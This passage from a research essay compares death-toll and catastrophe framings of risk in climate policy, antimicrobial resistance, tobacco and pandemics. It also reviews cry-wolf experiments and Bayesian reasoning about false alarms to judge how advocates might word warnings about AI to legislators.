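Nordhaus still supported action on climate change. He titled his book on the subject *The Climate Casino*, and an essay in the magazine Asterisk cites him for the view that the risk alone is reason enough to hedge. He was right that an infinite expected loss can't guide policy. But Weitzman's more modest point still holds, because an average is a fair summary of a risk only if the probability of a loss falls quickly enough as the loss gets larger. An advocate can therefore give two figures, such as the loss in a typical year and the chance of a loss above some very large amount. This is close to the curve Kaplan and Garrick recommended for nuclear accidents.

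### Should scientists publicize worst cases?

Climate scientists have also argued about how much to say about worst-case outcomes. *The best case for worst case scenarios*, by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), discusses three reasons the subject causes so much trouble.

It is hard to tell which worst cases are plausible. Schmidt rules out a sudden release of enough methane to seriously affect the global climate, because there isn't that much methane available and earlier warm periods in the Arctic did not cause one. But nobody predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, even though chemists already knew the relevant reactions in theory.

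The second is the suspicion that scientists censor themselves out of caution. Schmidt doubts this, since several had made dramatic predictions about vanishing Arctic sea ice, which others criticized for lacking a physical basis. A fellow climate scientist disagreed in the comments, writing that scientists who make bold claims risk ridicule from colleagues and that consensus reports drift toward whatever most of their authors can accept. Another commenter pointed out that scientists tend to leave out what their models can't simulate, as they did with unstable ice sheets in early estimates of sea level rise. This is the better objection to Schmidt because it doesn't assume that scientists are timid.

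The third is the theory that scientists play down the worst cases because they think fear discourages people. Schmidt sees little evidence that they do, and warns that scientists who did so would lose credibility if the public found out. Later experiments would not justify the strategy either, because fear reduced support in some groups and increased intentions to act in others. A scientist therefore can't know in advance that hiding a plausible disaster will help.

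Schmidt thinks scientists should discuss plausible worst cases and stop dwelling on impossible ones. He writes that "we have to be incredibly stupid and incredibly unlucky" to reach the worst outcomes.

A worst case can also mislead people when scientists present it as the default. The Asterisk essay criticizes researchers for presenting an extreme emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", although it assumed that coal use per person would grow sixfold by 2100. The essay is a polemic against much of the climate movement, but this criticism is fair. A scenario like RCP8.5 is useful for studying unlikely, extreme outcomes if readers know what would have to go wrong for it to happen. The essay is just as critical of advocates who shifted their focus to current harms, and accuses them of exaggerating the role of climate change in today's disasters.

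### What carries over to AI

Weitzman could start from published estimates of climate sensitivity. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide and temperature for decades, and they agree on the basic physics that connects them. AI risk has no equivalent quantity and no agreed model linking more capable systems to a death toll. Weitzman himself included "runaway computer systems" in a list of other possible catastrophes, but had no probabilities for them. His argument can't be used to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, but it is still a reason to distrust an average annual loss from AI, because people who don't know the right model also don't know how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows.

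Nordhaus's point that governments can respond also applies to some AI harms better than others. A legislature can see fraud losses rising year by year. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe would probably give some warning too. A sudden takeover by a superintelligent system might give none, leaving governments no chance to correct their policy.

The weak effects of climate frames may not carry over to AI either. Bernauer and McGrath think their participants had already heard so many competing claims about climate change that one more text made little difference. They expected framing to matter more for people who know little about an issue or have no firm opinion. Many officials fit that description when Hatz and colleagues surveyed them about AI in 2022 and 2023, though fewer do as campaigns and lobbyists reach them.

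The remedies for climate change and AI harms also differ. Climate policies often mean that voters pay more for fuel or drive less, while most proposed AI laws restrict companies. Ordinary people may therefore have less reason to resist a warning about AI than one about climate change, although the companies have plenty of reason to resist it.

The doom text's effect on climate skeptics is more worrying for advocates of the catastrophe frame. Those skeptics were a minority, but far fewer people are convinced that AI could cause human extinction than are convinced of climate change. If people who doubt that AI could cause extinction respond to warnings as the climate skeptics did, most of the audience could react badly.

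## What has public health shown about death tolls and epidemic warnings?

Public health campaigners have used both frames for decades, so their record can show what governments did over many years, not just what people said after reading a message. The cases of drug-resistant infections, tobacco and pandemics stand out. These histories don't test the effect of either frame, because we can't observe what governments would have done if the message had been different, and in each case events, budgets and organized interests also influenced them.

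### The forecast of 10 million deaths

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the economist Jim O'Neill to review the problem. O'Neill's team forecast that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050.

The UK government's *UK leads the global antibiotics revolution*, which announced the review's final report in 2016, used both frames in one paragraph. It translated the forecast of 10 million deaths a year into one death every three seconds, and it described the review's purpose as keeping the world out of "the dark ages of medicine". The forecast itself mixes the frames, because it is an annual count, like a chronic cost, but of deaths that haven't happened yet.

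De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, traced how consultants at KPMG produced it:

1. They took the number of bloodstream infections from a network of European hospitals, in which large specialist hospitals were overrepresented, and applied the rate to whole countries. Countries outside the network got its average rate multiplied by their population.
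2. They multiplied by the share of infections that were resistant. That share is too high wherever doctors test only their sickest patients.
3. They added lung, wound and urinary infections using ratios from two small studies, one with 12 relevant resistant bloodstream infections and the other with four.
4. They multiplied by the extra risk of death from resistance, using rates between 0.2% and 30% from an earlier European report that did not explain how it got them.
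5. They apparently assumed that resistance would soon rise by 40 percentage points and that infections would double.

The last step alone can multiply the toll by ten. If 10% of infections are resistant now, a rise of 40 percentage points makes the share five times as large, and doubling the number of infections then makes ten times as many resistant ones. The review called its numbers "broad brush estimates" but gave no range for the 10 million. De Kraker and colleagues agreed that resistance was a serious and growing problem, but worried that an unreliable figure would hurt efforts to fight it.

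Researchers have since produced much better estimates. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in the *Lancet* in 2024, drew on 520 million records and counted deaths in two ways. Attributable deaths would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs. Associated deaths would not have happened without the infections, so they also include people who would have died even if their infections had been treatable.

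| | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

O'Neill's figure is more than five times the attributable forecast for 2050. The two are not fully comparable, because the review also covered malaria and HIV, as *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing of Antimicrobial Peptides to Better Predict Efficacy* notes, while the *Lancet* study covered only bacteria. An advocate could defend the 10 million by citing the 8.22 million, but that would mean switching to the looser definition.

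The newer study also found a more mixed trend than "a growing crisis" suggests. Associated deaths rose only from 4.77 million in 1990 to 4.94 million in 2019, despite a much larger world population, because fewer people were dying of severe infections overall. Deaths among young children fell by more than half, while deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80%.

Despite this, the original forecast is still in use. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, a 2026 article, gives the 10 million figure a few lines after the 1.14 million. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 against the outcome for decades, which makes it easier to keep using.

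### Wellcome's message tests

Wellcome, a British foundation that had helped fund O'Neill's review, later tested ways to talk about resistance. Its *Reframing Resistance* (2019) combined 18 focus groups with a survey of 12,169 people in Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Thailand and Kenya. Respondents rated how much each message made them feel that resistance was a priority. A message's score is the percentage who answered "to a great extent" or "to some extent" minus the percentage who answered "a little" or "not at all". If everyone answered, a score of 56 means that 78% gave one of the first two answers and 22% gave one of the last two.

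| Message | Score |
|---|---|
| Resistance affects vulnerable people | 67 |
| One of this generation's greatest problems, but action now can make a difference | 60 |
| A return to the "dark ages of medicine" | 57 |
| An "antibiotic apocalypse" | 56 |
| 700,000 deaths a year now, as many as live in a named city | 55 |
| 10 million deaths a year by 2050 | 54 |
| One of this generation's greatest problems | 50 |
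| A financial crisis | 43 |
| Damage to trade and tourism | 36 |

Messages about death tolls and messages about catastrophe did about equally well. Raising the toll from 700,000 to 10 million did not make the message more effective. This fits the finding that fear levels off as the number of victims grows, although the larger toll was also further in the future. Messages about economic harm did worst, which matches the poor results of economic messages in research on climate and health and is discouraging for anyone who plans to present AI's costs in dollars. Adding a few words of hope gained 10 points.

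Wellcome's advice went beyond what these results support. In a press release titled *Stop talking about the 'antibiotic apocalypse', report warns*, Wellcome claimed that such language "fails to create a sense of urgency", but in the survey the apocalypse message scored slightly higher than either death toll. The case against the word comes from the focus groups, where people called it sensationalist and compared it to clickbait. Wellcome also told campaigners to talk about the present, though the present and future death tolls scored almost the same. It told them not to single out vulnerable groups, though the message that did so scored highest.

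The focus groups may still have detected a real credibility problem. A group has time to get suspicious, while a survey respondent reads one sentence and moves on. A legislator who must defend a bill is in a position more like the group's. That is a reason to test credibility properly, since Wellcome's survey did not measure it.

A randomized trial, *Framing superbugs* (Metcalfe, Aldalooj and colleagues, 2021), found that Wellcome's recommended wording affects behavior. The trial gave 1,934 people either one of four texts that followed Wellcome's guidelines or a text based on United Nations material. Those who read the texts that followed the guidelines were more likely to donate money or sign a petition. The trial tested combinations of recommendations, so it can't show whether leaving out apocalyptic language helped.

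A warning of catastrophe worked in another trial. In *Seeing an apocalyptic post-antibiotic future lowers antibiotics expectations and requests*, Sirota and Juanchich (2024) showed some of their 378 participants a short film set after antibiotics have failed. Viewers became less inclined to ask a doctor for antibiotics for an imagined ear infection. But asking for antibiotics is a personal decision, and viewers might have felt differently about a tax or a new agency.

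### What governments paid for

O'Neill's 2014 report prompted the British government to set up the Fleming Fund, according to *UK government shutters aid program* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The fund began in 2015 with £265 million to help poorer countries track resistant infections. CIDRAP's *UK announces funding to boost global fight against antimicrobial resistance* reports that the government announced up to £210 million for similar work in 2023 and later up to £85 million more.

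The forecast probably helped, but Cameron had commissioned the review because he already took the problem seriously. The drug industry also welcomes some of the spending, such as public payments for developing new antibiotics, which sell badly because doctors hold them in reserve. England's health service now offers such payments through a subscription. By contrast, many companies would rather not have the AI regulation that campaigners are asking for.

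The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) found that the government had spent over £560 million on its program in four years but made very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people. The next national plan set easier targets.

Then the government closed the Fleming Fund. In *Fleming Fund* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Baroness Merron said Britain was cutting foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income because of pressures on security and defense. The fund would end by March 2026. She said resistance "remains a priority". O'Neill told the *Times* that the decision was "pretty astonishing" and would save little.

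Nobody had refuted the forecast or shown that the threat had shrunk. In July 2025, the Mail & Guardian's *Aid cuts, including by UK, undermine progress on fight against superbugs* (2025) reported a new estimate that drug resistance might cost the world economy up to $2 trillion a year by 2050. Ministers therefore had a death toll, an annual cost and a warning of medical collapse when they cut the fund. The fund was part of the aid budget, and the people it helped most directly could not vote in Britain.

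Other governments have also promised more than they have funded. In a 2026 World Health Organization survey, 173 of 183 countries had a national plan on antimicrobial resistance, but only 22% reported both the necessary funding and full implementation, according to EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026). Fletcher (2026), in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*, likewise describes action as lagging far behind the commitments countries made at the United Nations in 2024.

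### Tobacco and the patient count

Tobacco is the best example of a true chronic cost frame, since governments publish its death toll as a yearly total.

Epidemiologists can't tell which smokers would have died of lung cancer anyway, so they estimate the share of deaths that smoking caused. If *p* is the proportion of people who smoke and *R* is how many times likelier smokers are to die of a disease, then

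> share of deaths caused by smoking = *p*(*R* − 1) ÷ [1 + *p*(*R* − 1)]

If 20% of people smoke and smoking raises the risk of dying from a disease twentyfold, smoking accounts for 3.8 ÷ 4.8, or 79%, of deaths from that disease. Researchers repeat the calculation for each disease and add up the deaths. In 2014 the US Surgeon General estimated that smoking killed about 480,000 Americans a year and cost at least $289 billion a year in medical care and lost productivity.

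Policy took much longer than the science:

| Year | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1964 | The Surgeon General concludes that smoking causes lung cancer in men |
| 1966 | Warning labels appear on cigarette packs |
| 1971 | Cigarette advertising leaves television and radio |
| 1990 | Smoking ends on almost all domestic flights |
| 1998 | Tobacco companies settle with 46 states |
| 2009 | Congress lets the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco |

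The first and last rows are 45 years apart, and for most of that time the tobacco industry paid for research and publicity meant to cast doubt on the evidence.

Cost estimates mattered most in court. Smokers who sued tobacco companies nearly always lost, partly because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke. Other states followed, and leaked documents showed that executives had known far more about the dangers than they had admitted. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their marketing. They promptly raised the price by 45 cents a pack, which also discouraged smoking.

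The yearly cost became powerful when someone could demand payment for it. No one had to use it to persuade a reluctant legislature, and it might have achieved little without the lawyers and the leaks.

Indoor smoking bans depended on the much smaller number of deaths from second-hand smoke, about 41,000 of the 480,000 in the 2014 estimate, but those victims had not agreed to the risk. Wellcome observes that tight restrictions came as the debate moved from the smoker's own health to second-hand smoke. *A CRISPR New World*, a study of attitudes to genetic modification, cites similar research finding that tobacco regulation gained support when people saw cigarettes as a defective product rather than an individual choice.

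Smoking bans had more in their favor than the change of frame. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25% in the mid-1990s, so each new ban annoyed a smaller share of voters. Flight attendants, who had to breathe the smoke at work, also campaigned hard for the ban on planes. Still, the comparison is useful for AI. A fraud victim resembles the bystander more than the smoker, while someone harmed by a chatbot they chose to use may be treated like the smoker.

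Anyone who argues that a harm matters because it costs the treasury money also invites opponents to look for savings, a risk that counting deaths does not carry. In 2001, a study commissioned by Philip Morris concluded that smoking had saved the Czech government about $147 million in 1999, in part because smokers died before they could collect much in pensions. The public was disgusted, and the company apologized.

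### Pandemics and the money that follows them

Pandemic preparedness is closer to the catastrophe frame, since its advocates warn of a disaster that may not come for decades. Congress has usually paid after a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda:

| Outbreak | Emergency funding from Congress |
|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005–06 | $6.1 billion |
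| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | $7.7 billion |
| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.1 billion |

Regular budgets, however, shrank. The main federal grant for state and local health emergency preparedness fell from about $940 million in 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, to $675 million in 2020, a cut of 28% before adjusting for inflation. A similar program for hospitals lost nearly half its funding between 2004 and 2020.

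The two patterns interacted during the Zika outbreak. President Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion in February 2016, and Congress took until September to approve a smaller sum. In the meantime, the administration moved $589 million from other accounts, most of it unspent money set aside for Ebola.

Bird flu is the exception that should interest advocates of the catastrophe frame, because Congress paid to prepare for a human pandemic that had not started. But the virus was already killing people in Asia, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown Americans what an unprepared government looked like. Nobody can say how much money the warning would have raised without those deaths and the hurricane.

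Experts have also tried presenting pandemics as a chronic cost. In 2016 an international commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics cost the world an average of $60 billion a year, and recommended spending $4.5 billion a year to reduce the danger. Governments did not follow the recommendation. Hardly anyone outside the field was discussing the subject either. Wellcome found about 12,600 English-language tweets on epidemic preparedness in the year to October 2018, compared with 6.5 million on climate change.

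COVID-19 then proved the warnings right and killed millions of people. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. The following year, a deal over the federal debt limit took back roughly $27 billion in unspent COVID-19 money. In March 2025 the health department moved to cancel another $11.4 billion in grants from the pandemic period, mostly to state and local health bodies. Much of this money was for responding to COVID-19, so the cuts overstate the loss to preparedness. But Congress's failure to fund a long-term program even after the warnings came true suggests that governments don't neglect catastrophes mainly because they doubt the forecasters.

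The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that pandemic preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year from donors. A new Pandemic Fund raised about $2 billion in total in its first two years.

Exhaustion, inflation and bitter arguments over masks and vaccines explain this better than disbelief does, since everyone had just lived through a pandemic. Preparedness also lacks a constituency between outbreaks. Cancer has patients and their families, but the people whom a future pandemic or AI catastrophe would kill don't know who they are.

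In 2006, while Congress was still frightened of bird flu, it created a lasting agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. When COVID-19 arrived fourteen years later, the agency already had the staff and legal powers to finance vaccines. Advocates who expect a brief period of alarm about AI may therefore achieve more by having a bill for a permanent agency ready than by asking for a large sum of money.

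## What happens to trust when a predicted disaster does not come?

A government that creates an agency during a scare may have to defend it through many quiet years. People may stop believing in the danger, or stop trusting the person who warned them. When people trust warnings less or respond to them less after false alarms, researchers call it the cry wolf effect, after Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who lied about a wolf. Experiments have found that people also lose some trust in honest forecasters after false alarms, though usually much less than the villagers lost in the boy. Nearly all of this research is about weather or simple betting games, and none of the experiments below tested legislators.

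### Why good advice is often a false alarm

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to keep a town's roads free of ice through 60 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. A student who didn't salt paid a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

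A computer aid advised most of the students to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a set level, which differed between groups. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights:

| Aid advises salting at | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% chance | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
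| 30% chance | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest advice, in the second row, was still a false alarm almost two times in three. Raising the level produced fewer false alarms but more missed freezes, which cost more. With disasters, the gap between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm is far greater. If a precaution costs a thousandth of what the disaster would, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the disaster is above 0.1%. At that probability, 999 of every 1,000 warnings will be false alarms.

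Students whose aid was wrong 68% of the time trusted it less, followed its advice less and made worse decisions than students whose aid was wrong 64% of the time. LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The extra false alarms may not be the only cause. The aid with more false alarms advised salting on 56 nights out of 60, so students may have ignored it because it gave the same advice almost every night.

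Lowering the false alarm rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. At the 20% level, students who saw only the advice made the recommended choice 11% more often than students who got no advice, and students who also saw the probability made it 20% more often.

### Should a warning give advice or odds?

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared the two more directly. In each of 100 rounds, students could either risk losing 100 tokens or pay a fee to avoid the risk. In the expensive version the fee was 75 tokens, so paying made sense only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. The chance averaged 50%, so a student with no forecast did best by always taking the risk. Students therefore had to depart from their usual choice to follow a forecast that favored paying, much as legislators have to do something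 new to act on a warning about AI.

| What students saw | Paid when they should have | Took the risk when they should have |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% |
| A recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| The probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Recommendations were good at keeping students to their usual choice, but probabilities were much better at getting them to depart from it. False alarms help explain the difference. Students became less willing to change their usual choice as more forecasts turned out wrong, and their willingness fell most when they saw only recommendations. Bolton and Katok attribute that larger drop to the false certainty of an unqualified recommendation. Probabilities reduced this cry wolf effect but did not remove it.

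In a second study, they told some students how they had calculated the recommendation. This slightly reduced the effect of false alarms but did not significantly improve students' choices. An advocate who tells a legislator that experts have "taken the uncertainty into account" may therefore gain much less than one who gives the probability.

However, the students had good reason to trust the numbers. The computer generated losses with exactly the stated probability, and the students could watch the results for 100 rounds. Nobody can offer a legislator that kind of proof for a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, so stating a probability may help an AI warning less than it helped in the game.

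In a British online experiment, false alarms also weakened people's response to warnings but did not end it. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, asked members of the public how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather in each of ten seasons. Some participants got forecasts that exaggerated the danger and had false alarms in 48% of their first nine seasons, compared with 13% for those with accurate forecasts. The false alarms lowered what they offered for protection after a warning, but they still offered more when the stated probability was higher. The stated probability affected their offers much more than past false alarms did.

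Early errors may do the most lasting damage to trust. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people who first received very inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. A failed prediction may therefore hurt a new campaign with no record of success more than an established one.

People also respond better to an unreliable alarm if they can check it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four laboratory experiments in which 256 participants monitored an alarm while doing other tasks. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most people ignored many of them. Letting people check the alarm against other data greatly reduced how often they did so, although their workload affected the result. For AI, this might mean giving a committee the test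 results or incident reports behind a warning, and enough time to read them, so that its members need not rely on the advocate's record.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

The evidence from real warnings is more mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, yet people still take shelter, so the cry wolf effect must be weaker than in the fable.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

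In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done after a recent warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how common people *thought* false alarms were, and 65% rated them as very rare or nonexistent. False alarms that people hadn't noticed seem unlikely to have reduced their trust. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to take shelter.

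*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. Actual false alarm rates did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were *more* likely to take it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that James Spann, a meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, is sure that false alarms killed people in the region's 2011 tornadoes. The surveys make his certainty look excessive, but they don't prove him wrong, because they took place five years after the tornadoes and relied on people's memories.

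Trainor and colleagues report that earlier research on hurricanes and floods also mostly found no cry wolf effect. People who leave home before a hurricane can usually see afterward that the storm was real and that it turned or weakened. A legislator who hears a warning about AI may never see comparable evidence that the danger was real.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but then they miss more disasters. Since 2012, the share of tornado warnings that are false alarms has fallen in the United States, and so has the share of tornadoes that forecasters detect. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, cited in Lim and colleagues) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond to future warnings. An advocate who keeps quiet about a real danger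 to avoid embarrassment therefore risks their credibility as well as other people's lives.

### Forty-eight expired forecasts

Forecasts of climate catastrophe resemble AI warnings more than tornado sirens do, because they concern a single enormous event that may be decades away. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 forecasts of a climate apocalypse made since the first Earth Day, in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe. Carnegie Mellon University, where both researchers work, gives these figures in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

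About 43% of the 79 forecasts did not mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, while other forecasters did so less than half the time. Forecasts made before 2000 put the apocalypse an average of 22 years away, and later ones still put it 21 years away.

Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence, which Rode and Fischbeck measured by counting search results. Careful warnings may therefore get less attention, but the researchers did not test this by varying the wording of forecasts. The difference could also arise because celebrities get more coverage than scientists and are more likely to leave out the uncertainty.

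Rode and Fischbeck worry that repeated failed forecasts will undermine trust in climate science, but they did not measure trust. People clearly still believe in climate change; average belief was nearly 86 out of 100 in the 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues. Belief might have been higher without the failed forecasts, or it might have been the same because most people may never have heard of them.

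The count of 48 failures also needs some care, because if an apocalypse forecast came true, there might be nobody left to count it as a success. And some of the forecasts were conditional. The then Prince Charles, for example, warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted in time. When such a deadline passes, the collapse may have become unavoidable without having happened yet. That makes the forecast hard to refute, though a listener who remembers the date may still decide it was wrong.

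### What five quiet years should do to a belief

Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that the chance of an AI disaster is 10% a year or 1% a year. If it is 10%, the chance of five years without a disaster is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it is 1%, the chance is 0.99⁵, or 95%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the new probability of the 10% view:

> (0.5 × 0.59) ÷ (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.38

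Five quiet years should therefore lower the legislator's belief in the higher figure from 50% to about 38%. That is a substantial drop, but the higher figure is still quite plausible. If an advocate had said flatly that the disaster would happen by year five, five quiet years would prove the claim false, and its probability would fall to zero however confident the legislator had been in it.

The calculation assumes that the danger stays constant. Many people who warn about AI think it is growing, because AI systems are becoming more capable. Suppose they put the chance of disaster at 1% in the first year, rising by one percentage point a year to 10% in year ten, while the rival view is still a constant 1%. Five quiet years now lower belief in the more alarming view only from 50% to 47%, because the early years would probably be quiet under both views.

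| Quiet years so far | Belief in a constant 10% | Chance of disaster next year | Belief in a rising danger | Chance of disaster next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 4.4% | 47% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% | 38% | 4.8% |

The last column shows that a legislator who takes the rising danger seriously should worry more about the coming year after ten quiet years than at the start, even though the legislator is now less confident in the alarming view. The quiet years are evidence about weaker systems than the ones now causing concern.

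The same argument can serve as an excuse. An advocate who predicted a constant 10% risk, then claims after five years without a disaster that the risk is rising, is protecting the warning from the evidence. The argument deserves much weight only if the advocate said in advance how fast the danger would grow.

Real legislators probably don't calculate this way. People who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, so five quiet years could lower legislators' belief by more than 12 percentage points. No experiment has measured how large the drop would be.

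### Losing faith in the speaker

A failed forecast can change people's beliefs about the danger and about the forecaster by different amounts. Suppose a legislator has independent reasons to put the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 2%, and then hears an activist say that one is certain to happen within five years. If it doesn't, the legislator should stop trusting the activist's predictions. But the 2% estimate should hardly change, since it already implied a 90% chance of five years without a disaster.

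People may blame a forecaster even for a reasonable warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, the most common answer was a justified warning about an event that didn't happen. But 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them thought the forecasters had lied. People who believe that are unlikely to care what probability the forecasters stated.

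Explaining why a warning was a false alarm may help. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Brenda Mackie of University College London says that people who understand the reason usually respond just as well to the next warning. She adds that a properly constructed warning isn't wrong just because nothing happens, in the same way that buying fire insurance isn't a mistake if the house doesn't burn down. The comparison is fair, but homeowners can look up how often houses burn down, while policymakers have no similar record for AI disasters.

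Forecasters who care about their reputations also have a reason to say nothing. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2020) analyzes a mathematical model in which an audience can't tell competent forecasters from quacks. In the model, a forecast hurts the forecaster's reputation in the short run, and hurts it more the later it comes, while staying silent slowly improves it. If real audiences behave like the one in the model, an AI expert who privately sees a serious danger may find it safer to let others give the warning.

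### When success looks like a false alarm

If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it can later look like a false alarm. Two influenza warnings and the year 2000 computer problem show how hard it can be to tell the difference.

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and tests showed that the virus had infected many others at the base. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the program in December. They suspended it after reports that the vaccine was causing a rare form of paralysis, with roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

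Vaccination doesn't explain why no epidemic came, because it didn't begin until October, and by then the virus had shown no sign of spreading beyond the base. The warning was therefore a false alarm, though not necessarily an unreasonable one. Ford had called an epidemic only a "very real possibility", but that vague phrase did little to protect the program's reputation. Hedging without a number may not be much of a defense, especially when the precaution itself harms people.

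In 2009 a different swine flu did cause a pandemic, but it was milder than many officials had feared. British officials published a worst case of 65,000 UK deaths, which newspapers put in their headlines. An official review later counted 457. Vaccination explains little of the gap, since it started only in October, after the first wave. The officials had presented 65,000 as an upper limit for planning, so a much lower toll did not prove them wrong. But many people remembered the figure as a prediction, and critics accused health authorities of creating a needless scare.

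The year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong in January 2000. People who had done the repairs said they had prevented a disaster, while skeptics said the risk had always been small.

Both sides had some evidence. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, so they knew many of the faults were real before they fixed them. Some errors got through. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down syndrome in their pregnancies. But countries such as Italy spent much less and also had few serious failures. This suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, though those countries also benefited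 from software that American companies had already repaired.

An AI law could lead to the same argument. If a legislature requires safety tests and no disaster follows, advocates will credit the tests and opponents will say the danger was imaginary. The law could make this dispute easier to settle by requiring companies to report the dangerous faults they find and fix. Those reports would be far better evidence of prevention than the absence of a disaster. If companies found no such faults after years of honest testing, that would be evidence for the opponents' view.

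### One warning in three wordings

AI forecasts vary a great deal in how they handle uncertainty. Three invented versions of one warning, each given to a committee by an advocate in January 2027, show why this matters.

> **Certainty:** AI will cause a disaster that kills at least a million people by the end of 2031.

> There is a 10% chance each year that AI will cause a disaster that kills at least a million people. That makes about a 41% chance by the end of 2031.

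> If companies release AI systems that can design new viruses, and no outside body has tested those systems first, the chance of a disaster that kills at least a million people will be 10% a year until testing begins.

Suppose it is January 2032 and there has been no disaster, so the first advocate was wrong. If Congress passed a safety law in 2029, the advocate can say, perhaps correctly, that it prevented the disaster. But the original warning did not allow for prevention, so this explanation will sound like an excuse, and an opponent can discredit it just by quoting the warning.

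The second advocate gave a 59% chance that nothing would happen, so they considered quiet years the more likely outcome. A legislator who started with even odds between the 10% and 1% estimates should now give the 10% estimate a 38% chance of being right. Opponents may still call the forecast a failure, and the advocate can't prove otherwise from a single event. A record of many smaller forecasts would help. If an advocate has given 20 different events a 10% chance and two or three of them have happened, a legislator has some reason to take the next 10% forecast seriously. Rode and Fischbeck similarly urge climate scientists to make modest, shorter-term predictions so that people can judge how accurate they are.

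A legislator judging the third version must first ask whether its condition came true. If no company released such a system without testing, the five quiet years are not evidence for or against the warning. If companies released untested systems for two years before testing began, only those two years count, and belief in the 10% figure should fall from 50% to about 45%. This version also makes it easier to tell prevention from a false alarm than the other two do, because it names the step that would reduce the danger. But it works only if people can check the condition. An advocate could use "unless we act now" to explain away any outcome, because nobody can say what would count as acting.

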